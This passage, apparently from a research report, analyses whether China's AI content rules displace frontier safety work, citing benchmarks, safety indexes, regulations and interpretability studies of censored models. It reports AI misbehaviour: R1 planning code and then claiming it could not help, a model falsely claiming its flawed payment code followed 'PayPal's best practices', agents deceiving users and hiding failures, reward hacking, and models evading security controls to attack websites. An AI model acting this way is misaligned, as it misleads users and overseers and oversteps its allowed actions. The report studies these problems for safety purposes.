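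CrowdStrike also found similar and often more extreme biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A developer who trains on another model's output may therefore copy its political side effects too.

CrowdStrike's follow-up supports its first experiment, but both come from the same company, which sells security products. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, accepted that the worry about emergent misalignment was justified, but it is a commentary on CrowdStrike's work, not an independent replication.

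### Does censorship teach a model to be dishonest?

A model is dishonest if it has information pointing to one answer but presents another as true. An honest model can still be wrong, and it can openly refuse to answer. But claiming to have no information about Tiananmen would be dishonest if the model could describe the events in another conversation.

A value mandate can reward this kind of dishonesty. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that soldiers killed protesters during the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but annotators prefer an answer that omits the killings. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to give an answer that conflicts with what it learned. On ordinary subjects, annotators usually reward accuracy. The model could satisfy both preferences by learning specific exceptions, giving approved answers about Tiananmen and accurate ones about chemistry. Or it could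 learn a more general rule of giving whatever answer its judge wants. Both would score equally well on the training questions, so a content test wouldn't show which one the model had learned.

Researchers have shown the narrow kind of withholding in R1. CrowdStrike found that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. In many of these refusals, R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning and then answered that it could not help. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that R1 discussed topics in its reasoning that it left out of its answers.

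A model's account of the facts can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the test's Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, according to TechRepublic, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The two studies used different questions, so their percentages are not comparable. The language gap does not prove dishonesty, because a model may have learned different things from its Chinese and English data.

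It is still unknown whether this generalises beyond politics. The closest thing to evidence is a CrowdStrike example in which R1 wrote a payment program with severe security flaws for a Tibetan institution and claimed that it followed "PayPal's best practices". But language models often overstate the quality of their work, and one example can't show that politics was the reason.

General tests of honesty have not shown that dishonesty is specific to Chinese models. Concordia used a benchmark called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia's summary does not name these models, but a Chinese value mandate is unlikely to explain so many low scores among 15 developers from several countries. Tests have also found that Chinese AI agents sometimes deceive users and conceal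 failures, and researchers have raised the same concerns about American systems.

A developer could test the conjecture by giving political training to only one of two identical copies of a model, then comparing how honest the copies are about medicine, accounting and their own mistakes. If political training reduced honesty on these subjects more than the same amount of harmless training did, that would suggest that the dishonesty had spread.

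### Other reasons for weak safeguards

Even if Chinese models are easier to misuse, content rules may have little to do with it. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update to an international scientific review, notes that openness makes it harder to control how people modify a model. A company also can't block suspicious users who run their own copies. But open release would not fully explain this, because Concordia found that open and closed models had similar safety levels overall, with open ones notably worse only in biology.

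Chinese law also requires less in this area. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks according to how capable a model is. SemiAnalysis also examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. Companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

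Companies outside China can neglect safety even when no state mandate on values distracts them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026. Their overall grades and their grades on two of the components are below.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
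| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The American company xAI and the French company Mistral failed overall alongside DeepSeek. But the Chinese companies' grades are uneven across categories. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms than Meta, xAI and Mistral, while all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. Content compliance could produce this pattern if it helped reduce everyday harms, such as discrimination, but not risks from weapons or loss of control. The pattern is based on only three Chinese companies, however, and could easily have other causes.

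Smaller safety teams and tighter budgets are another plausible reason. A start-up may lack the people and computing power to attack its own model repeatedly before launch, but companies publish too little about their staffing to show how much this matters.

Safeguards can also improve while the content rules stay much the same. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was safer than its predecessors in several of Fangcun's tests. The developers may have gained experience, hired more people or responded to criticism of their earlier models.

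## Whether content compliance displaces technical safety research

Chinese AI companies publish little about frontier risks, and they have to prepare for a content test that does not cover those risks. The test may have caused this neglect, but the companies might have done just as little without it, and they do not publish the staffing and budget records that could show which is true. Outsiders have a theory of how displacement could happen and some indirect evidence, much of it about universities and state laboratories rather than companies.

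### How a measured task can drive out an unmeasured one

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Even conscientious teachers face this trade-off, because they can't spend the same hour on test practice and something else.

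Applied to a Chinese AI company, the argument runs as follows:

1. A regulator can delay a chatbot that gives unacceptable political answers, so content compliance has a large and immediate payoff.
2. As far as outsiders know, regulators do not test chatbots for frontier risks before launch, so work on those risks has a small or distant payoff.
3. Both kinds of work need the same people and computing time.
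4. The company cannot quickly get more of either.
5. The company therefore moves people and computing time from frontier risks to content.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the third and fourth steps. Let e₁ be the company's effort on content compliance, e₂ its effort on frontier safety, and C(e₁, e₂) the total cost. Let a₁ and a₂ be what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the company. The company increases each effort until the cost of one more unit equals its value. If the regulator then raises a₁, effort on frontier safety changes at the rate

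∂e₂/∂a₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of work becomes more expensive as the company does more of it. The denominator is positive if costs rise steeply enough for the company to have a single best choice. The direction of the effect therefore depends on C₁₂, which measures how much more expensive one kind of work becomes when the company does more of the other.

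The theory alone does not predict that content compliance displaces frontier safety work, because the effect depends on the sign of C₁₂. If the two compete for the same engineers, C₁₂ is positive and the content rule reduces frontier safety work. If they have separate staff and budgets, C₁₂ is zero and the rule has no effect on it. If compliance produces tools that make frontier safety work cheaper, C₁₂ is negative and the rule increases it.

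The first two steps describe China fairly well, at least until 2026. The third is only partly true, because a specialist who writes test questions about Taiwan probably couldn't do interpretability research instead, but an engineer who fine-tunes the model could do either kind of work. The fourth is more plausible for a start-up than for Alibaba.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested that an employer who can't measure one task may do better to weaken the reward for the other, or to give the two tasks to different people. China has something like this division of labour. Companies do most of the content compliance, while universities and state laboratories do much of the published research on frontier risks.

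### An illustrative condition

The following condition is a simplified illustration. Suppose a content rule requires the work of c people, and the company hires g additional safety staff because of the rule. The remaining c − g people have to come from other safety work. Suppose also that a share s of the compliance work is reusable for other safety purposes, as a general classifier might be. That reusable work is worth cs people, so the net change in other safety work is

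cs − (c − g) = g − c(1 − s)

Other safety work shrinks if g is less than c(1 − s).

A company with c = 12 and g = 5 has to move seven people. If s = 0.25, the reusable work equals that of three people, so other safety work shrinks by the equivalent of four people. If s = 0.6, the reusable work equals that of 7.2 people, and other safety work grows by the equivalent of 0.2. Other safety work stays the same size when s is about 0.58.

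Nobody outside the companies knows any firm's values for c, s or g, and department names are little help in estimating them. ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility. But most of the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is finding, generating and cleaning training data, and checking its quality. An outsider who counted everyone in the department as safety staff would greatly overestimate g.

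The condition also assumes that the company had enough safety staff to move. A start-up may have only two safety researchers, or none. Displacement there would mean that managers don't hire researchers they would otherwise have hired, which would be much harder to detect than the closure of a team.

### The clause that disappeared

China's standards seem to be a direct example of content concerns displacing frontier risks. In CSET's translation, the February 2024 technical document TC260-003 told companies to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, including deception, self-replication and help with weapons.

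Three months later, the draft national standard omitted this passage, as Bit Wise noted. The final version omits it too. The content requirements thus gained the higher status of a national standard, while the reference to frontier risks disappeared.

Removing the clause probably changed little inside companies. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) noted that the document had no concrete measures for these risks. A company could have satisfied the clause without doing anything a regulator could see, so the clause added almost no incentive to do frontier safety work.

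The drafters may also have wanted to deal with such risks elsewhere. TC260, the committee that wrote both texts, led work on a separate AI Safety Governance Framework and released it in September 2024, four months after the draft standard. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that first framework as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new law. If so, the committee considered frontier risks but left them in a document that companies could ignore, while content stayed in the one they needed for filing.

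### What the companies do about frontier risks

Chinese AI companies have published little about the safety of their models. Only 31 of the 857 Chinese models that SemiAnalysis examined had a published safety result of any kind. In 2024, Concordia AI found that the safety explanations accompanying new models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek contained little about frontier risks.

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all failed the existential safety category in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The category covers technical safety research, support for outside researchers, internal monitoring and plans for controlling very advanced AI. None of the three had published a full safety framework, a document that explains how a company will identify and respond to severe risks. The institute called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity".

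The American and European companies outside the top three have no Chinese value mandate, yet they did not do much better than the Chinese companies, which weakens these grades as evidence of displacement. Overall scores in the index run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | F |
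| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the other three average 0.77. Six companies are too few for a proper comparison, and Meta has far more money than most of the others. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the institute's survey, so Alibaba and DeepSeek may have done safety work that the reviewers never saw. Even so, a company can neglect frontier safety without having to comply with China's content rules.

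The institute attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings in the index largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. If that is right, the ratings might have been even lower without regulation, though this regulation includes duties unrelated to political content.

Interviews give more direct evidence of companies' reasons. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, spoke to people in the industry at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. He adds that developers follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control over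 AI is largely absent from their priorities.

This fits the crowding-out argument that compliance takes time developers would otherwise spend on safety research. It also fits a simpler explanation, that developers do whatever the government requires and would do no more if it required less. Graylin's contacts did not describe a company that moved researchers from frontier safety to content compliance.

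Companies subject to the filing rules also appear to be doing more about frontier risks. In autumn 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot's Kimi had curbed help with offensive cyber operations, and that DeepSeek was trying to stop AI agents from reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The content rules were in force throughout, so complying with them evidently does not prevent such work, though it might still reduce the amount.

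### Research at universities and state laboratories

At first sight, the growth of Chinese safety research is the strongest evidence against displacement. For its 2024 report, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found an average of 6 a month in the seven months from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the next six. The increase came soon after the main content rule, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023.

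Part of the growth may come from researchers changing subject rather than doing more safety work. Concordia AI counted only papers about frontier models, mainly large models and AI for science. A researcher who switched from attacking small image classifiers to attacking chatbots would therefore raise the count without doing more research. Interest in large language models also grew worldwide during these months, and Chinese output might have grown faster without the content rules. The count ends in May 2024, well before the national standard took effect.

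The subjects of the research also changed. Concordia AI found that evaluations were paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, instead of just toxicity, bias and content security. For example:

- **SALAD-Bench**, from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, included more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and malware.
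- **OpenEval**, from Tianjin University, tested for power-seeking, self-awareness and a willingness to cooperate with other AI systems.
- **FLAMES**, also from the Shanghai laboratory, combined ordinary tests of harmlessness with tests of Chinese values such as harmony.

FLAMES shows that one research project can serve both content compliance and technical safety research, which makes it hard to say how much of the laboratory's time went to each. Interpretability remained a small part of the work Concordia AI counted. This is consistent with content compliance displacing the research least useful for passing a content test, but Concordia AI gives another explanation. Much Chinese interpretability work used models too small to be included in its count.

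Most of the people who wrote these papers did not have to file anything. Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, each with at least one senior author who had worked on three or more of the papers. Most of the groups were at universities. The two corporate groups the report names were a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States and Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American company.

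Growth in safety research at universities can't show that content rules left research at companies unaffected. Professors who publish papers on jailbreaking don't have to launch a chatbot or satisfy a regulator, and they can often apply for public money. China's National Natural Science Foundation, for instance, began accepting applications for projects on aligning large models with human values. University research could even grow while research at companies is being displaced, if researchers who wanted to study deception or loss of control left companies that gave them no time for it.

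University research can still benefit companies, and companies take part in some of it. For example, researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI, part of the technology company Tencent, studied backdoor attacks on AI agents that shop online or use software tools. A fairer test of displacement would count papers by company employees separately, before and after the content rules, and compare the counts with those for similar companies abroad. It would still miss research that companies keep private.

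### What the Shanghai laboratory can and cannot do

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the best example of frontier safety research growing outside the main companies. It trains its own large models, so its staff have the computing systems and engineering experience needed to test other advanced models. Graylin and Paul Triolo describe the laboratory's OpenCompass platform, which covers hundreds of tests, and its AI45 safety programme, which includes work on interpretability and the safety of AI used in science and robots.

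The laboratory has also worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing severe risks. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, the framework requires testing models for extreme-risk capabilities before release. This requirement goes well beyond the national content standard.

But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. It is also unclear whether the laboratory's findings affect regulators' decisions to approve models. Chinese researchers may therefore become very good at finding dangerous capabilities while companies continue to launch models that nobody has tested for them.

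The laboratory is also hard to classify as either a company or a research institution, because it develops models and has commercial operations while receiving government support. It helped draft TC260-003, alongside Baidu, Alibaba and several universities. The people who wrote the content rules therefore had access to expertise in frontier risks, although the final standard does not mention those risks.

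The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies launched in February 2025, is the country's self-described counterpart to the national AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its creation shows growing official interest in frontier risks, but it does not add staff to companies' safety teams.

### Promises and frameworks

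In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they promised to use red teaming to identify severe threats, to be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for keeping those models secure. The text closely resembled commitments that leading AI companies from several countries had made in Seoul earlier that year. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026).

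These commitments show that companies recognise the risks, but the public evidence that they have followed through is weak. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment about 18 months after the company signed. Holmström and Milgrom's argument would predict roughly this result when nobody checks the promise but a content test can delay a launch. The same grade would also be likely if DeepSeek had never intended to do much.

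State guidance has changed more clearly. TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in this version about people misusing open-source models and humans losing control of AI. The new version also added a principle about preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory quoted by China Daily, called the change a "major leap" because the main aim was now to keep the technology under human control.

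A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether AI's development will exceed human prediction and control. The framework also warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and allowing them to grow in scale, and an appendix is devoted to managing the risks of agents. But its principles also make AI innovation and development the "first priority", and like its predecessors it is a framework rather than a law.

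Binding rules have followed more slowly:

- China's revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China*. The same issue reported that new guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.
- In May 2026, three government bodies, including the CAC, issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.
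- China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to the same article.

The mandatory standard could matter most because it would have more legal force than the voluntary content standard, though its effect on research would depend on what companies had to test. Logging what an agent does would take little research, but showing that it does not deceive its overseers could take a great deal, because nobody yet has a fully reliable way to do so.

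Preparatory work is under way. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China*, and the committee's priorities for the year include agent safety and technical guardrails. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, also from *AI Safety in China*, describes a major standards body's 90-page report on agents, which covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

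Senior politicians have changed their language too. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Shanghai conference in July that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection leaves out signs of indifference. The quotation still matters because Chinese officials and companies pay close attention to what Xi says.

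The Chinese government added frontier risks to its concerns while keeping its content rules, so content regulation does not appear to have stopped the state from considering those risks. Whether companies can also address both depends on their staff and money, and content compliance is only one of several pressures on those resources.

### Competition, chips and weak demand

Several of these pressures began within a year of each other. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. If a Chinese company did less safety research in 2024 than expected, no one could identify the cause from the timing alone.

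After ChatGPT's release, Chinese developers saw how far behind they were and had a strong reason to assign their best engineers to catching up. The government also had reason to want them to catch up. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how regulators softened the draft Measures after scholars and companies objected. The draft had required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan considered effectively impossible. Because the government wanted growth enough to relax its political controls, it was unlikely to impose expensive tests for more distant dangers.

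Chinese companies have also faced severe competition at home. Graylin reports that they earn little there from chatbots and other text services, and that the number of models on show in Shanghai fell sharply within a year, from more than 100. A company that may not survive until next year will probably cut any work that does not help it win customers or get permission to operate. Competition has weakened safety promises elsewhere too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about what competitors do.

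Chip shortages are another plausible cause. Several people told Graylin that American restrictions left laboratories with fewer resources for testing and that companies short of computing power were more likely to cut corners. Engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, which takes them away from other work, just as content compliance might. These sources want the restrictions lifted, so they have a reason to blame the restrictions. Singer and Sheehan judge that the first controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

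Content compliance probably competes with safety research for people more than for chips. The content standard's minimum tests require only a few thousand model answers, which would take very little computing power. Fine-tuning takes more, but still far less than training a large model from scratch. A serious test of whether an agent can break into a computer network may involve many long attempts, each using much more computing power than answering a content-test question about Taiwan. If a company skips that test because it lacks chips, the content rules are unlikely to be the main cause of the shortage.

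Weak demand from regulators is harder to separate from displacement, because it is part of the same argument. In the notation used earlier, displacement would mean that e₂ is low because a₁ is high: the rewards for content compliance draw effort away from frontier safety. But e₂ could also be low just because a₂ is low, meaning that companies gain little from frontier safety work whatever the content rules require. Abolishing the content rules would increase safety research only in the first case.

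There is good evidence that a₂ has been low. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that safety in practice meant security and information control, with relatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

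Official evaluators have had little power to change this. In 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, launched a new round of safety assessments and invited companies to register (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026). A company that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register, but it must complete the content filing to launch a public chatbot.

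Weak demand for safety research explains more of the evidence than displacement by content compliance does. It explains why some companies meet detailed content requirements yet publish almost nothing on frontier risks, and why research has grown at institutions that have other reasons to do it. It also fits the signs of change at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026, when official concern was rising and the content rules were still in place. Displacement could still be important at small companies, where a dozen people working on compliance might be a quarter of the staff, but no published case shows it happening.

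The planned standard on agents may provide a better test. If companies hire people to meet it and keep their other safety research at the same level, that would suggest they had mainly lacked a reason to work on frontier risks. If they instead move people from their existing safety teams, that would suggest staff are scarce enough for one set of requirements to displace other work. Holmström and Milgrom's argument would then apply to the new standard as well, since a company could neglect interpretability to pass a test on agents just as easily as to pass one on political content.

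## How content regulation can help safety work, and how safety methods serve censorship

China's content rules have given its regulators years of practice in testing AI models and delaying launches. This experience with political censorship would help them regulate safety if they also tested for frontier risks. The rules also encourage developers to make models that hide facts they know, and researchers can use these models to learn how to detect dishonesty in others. But the methods that safety researchers invent can also make a government's censorship more effective.

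### Adding frontier risks to the filing

Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of AI when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. They have since learned by spending years working out test procedures with companies and reviewing the results, which Sheehan believes has made enforcement quicker and more reasonable. China also prefers a series of narrow rules to one comprehensive law, and each new rule reuses tools from earlier ones.

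According to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), regulators developed registration, model testing and technical standards mainly to stop AI from undermining existing controls on information. They have since used the same tools for labelling AI-generated content, for companion chatbots and for early safeguards on agents.

Regulation could next extend to frontier risks. Several state-affiliated laboratories already evaluate models, and in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) suggested that the government could write their evaluations into rules that require developers to test for certain dangers.

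Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific version in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A frontier safety policy is a developer's advance commitment to take certain precautions if its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A company might promise, for example, not to publish a model's parameters if tests show that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues want China to make such policies compulsory, along with tests for catastrophic risks.

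They fit the idea into China's Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Choosing the tests and thresholds in advance would count as prevention, and repeating the tests at set intervals would count as monitoring. The government's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

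Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that China would need new technical standards, but no new legal theory, to extend its existing filing requirement to advanced cyber and autonomous abilities. The filing could require companies to disclose these abilities and follow stricter rules for reporting retraining or new tools. Regulators could also set conditions on who may use a model.

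Past experience suggests that companies would take such a requirement seriously. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the generative AI rules, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Sheehan reports that some companies looked at what the rules required, gave up on generative AI, and turned to industrial uses of AI.

### What the existing system lacks

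Tests for content and tests for dangerous abilities measure different things. A content examiner checks how the model responds to an ordinary user, so refusing a forbidden question counts as a pass. An examiner of biological risk measures how much the model could do for a determined person, who might have a downloaded copy with the refusals removed, so the examiner learns very little from a refusal. The examiner has to bring out the model's full ability, often by giving it tools and hours to work on a task, and then judge whether the result would help someone without expert training.

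The numerical thresholds in China's content standard apply to how often a model gives an acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues regard them as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability, but the thresholds show only that regulators are willing to set numerical standards. A regulator could apply them for years without learning how to measure what a model can do.

A newer official project seems close to the old approach. In July 2026, a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the content standard. The project goes further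 by including automated stress tests and attempts to get round a model's restrictions, but none of the six dimensions is about weapons or loss of control.

Expertise is another obstacle, because people who can judge an answer about Taiwan may know nothing about viruses or network security. Some of the right skills exist elsewhere in China, at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, and Zhang and colleagues report that it rated the other two as high. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code. The CAC reportedly outsources some of its content testing already, so it could presumably ask CAICT to test for cyber risks. But most of CAICT's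 published results do not name the model, so customers can't use them to avoid a dangerous one.

The timing of the check would be harder to fix. Because the Interim Measures apply only to public services, the check comes just before launch and cannot prevent an accident during training or testing. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. The incidents led to calls for more secure testing environments. To address this kind of danger, Chinese regulators would need powers over what happens inside a company before it has a product to file.

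### China's AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself, unlike the British and American government institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government.

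The association is a coalition of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University in Beijing at its centre. This structure let the government avoid choosing one of several competing institutions to lead work on frontier risks. It also let China join international safety discussions without imposing binding requirements on its developers. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association largely because it wanted a role in those discussions.

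Some of its members do test models, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They check for problems ranging from harm to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues caution that the tests' quality is sometimes unclear. The association has also had some domestic influence. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese companies updated their voluntary safety commitments at a session it convened in July 2025 and promised to assess the risk of misuse in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the 2024 version joined. This may have helped build agreement among companies, but the association cannot stop a launch.

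### Pressure from another ministry

In October 2026, the Chinese government used trade law, not the chatbot filing, to act against offensive cyber abilities. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. The commerce ministry also required companies to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, before the rules were final. According to ChinaTalk, the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The content regulators also built a registry before they had a demanding test, but the commerce ministry did not need their staff or question banks to set up its own.

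Companies responded quickly to the proposal. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. The proposal did not cause all of the caution, since Z.ai had already carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. The government also had motives beyond safety, as an analyst quoted in the article said Beijing increasingly saw cyber abilities as strategic assets.

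Experience with content compliance may have helped safety work more modestly, by making training data easier to filter. Chinese developers already have staff and software for such filtering. The founder of the testing group Fangcun recommended removing material on cyberattacks from training data as an inexpensive but imperfect way to make published models harder to misuse.

Sheehan's argument is more convincing about authority and habit than about testing. China could order frontier-risk tests quickly, and companies would probably obey. The content system would provide the paperwork and the threat of delay, but much of the expertise would have to come from outside it.

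### Models that hide what they know

Researchers who want to detect lying by AI need a model that gives false answers when it has learned the correct ones. They have usually had to train a model to lie, but lies that researchers train into a model may be unusually easy to find. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models instead, because their developers had already trained them to censor.

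The researchers had an AI model write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. For comparison, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored American model and had a different model check them. The two Qwen3 models they studied often made false statements but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. This is good evidence that the models had learned the facts and usually suppressed them.

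When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored one. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had similar accuracy and used less computation, even though the researchers had trained it on data unrelated to Chinese censorship. This suggests that falsehoods produce some of the same internal activity whatever the subject, so a similar probe might catch a model that lies about its own mistakes.

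The results might not carry over to a model that is trying to deceive its overseers. Qwen3 seems to repeat specific falsehoods that it learned in training, while such a model could have a reason to disguise its internal activity as well as its answers. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so their results are weaker evidence about subjects on which a model never answers truthfully. They tried several ways of making the models more truthful, and some worked on larger models too, but none removed all the false answers.

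One excluded model, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, stated falsehoods much less often than R1 itself. However, CrowdStrike had found that a model of this kind shared R1's bias towards insecure code. Some side effects of political training may therefore spread between models more than others.

### Finding where a model decides to refuse

Censored models also help researchers study how a network turns a sensitive question into a refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) distinguishes recognising political content from acting on that recognition, which it calls routing. Yi, one of the models it examines, recognised political content internally but had not learned to censor its answers, so a model can detect that a subject is sensitive and still discuss it freely.

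The same paper reports that in four of the five models, the internal signal for political sensitivity was unrelated to the signal for safety. In the fifth, GLM, the relationship depended on which texts the researchers used to measure it. If the two signals are separate, making a model stricter about political questions need not make it stricter about requests for malware. This fits the weak link between political strictness and resistance to misuse in tests of Chinese models. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured how the models represented the two subjects but did not test whether training a model on one improved it on the other.

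Political censorship and safety refusals may be more alike in what happens after the model detects the content. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) traced refusal in Qwen3-8B, where a signal that detects the content forms at layers 15 and 16. A small component called a gate head then passes on an instruction, which other components amplify into a refusal. The researchers fully analysed Qwen and two American models, Phi and Gemma, and screened nine others less thoroughly. They tested both Chinese political censorship and harmful requests. If both kinds of refusal work this way, studying censorship could help explain why safeguards against dangerous requests sometimes fail. The researchers do not claim that other trained behaviours have the same structure.

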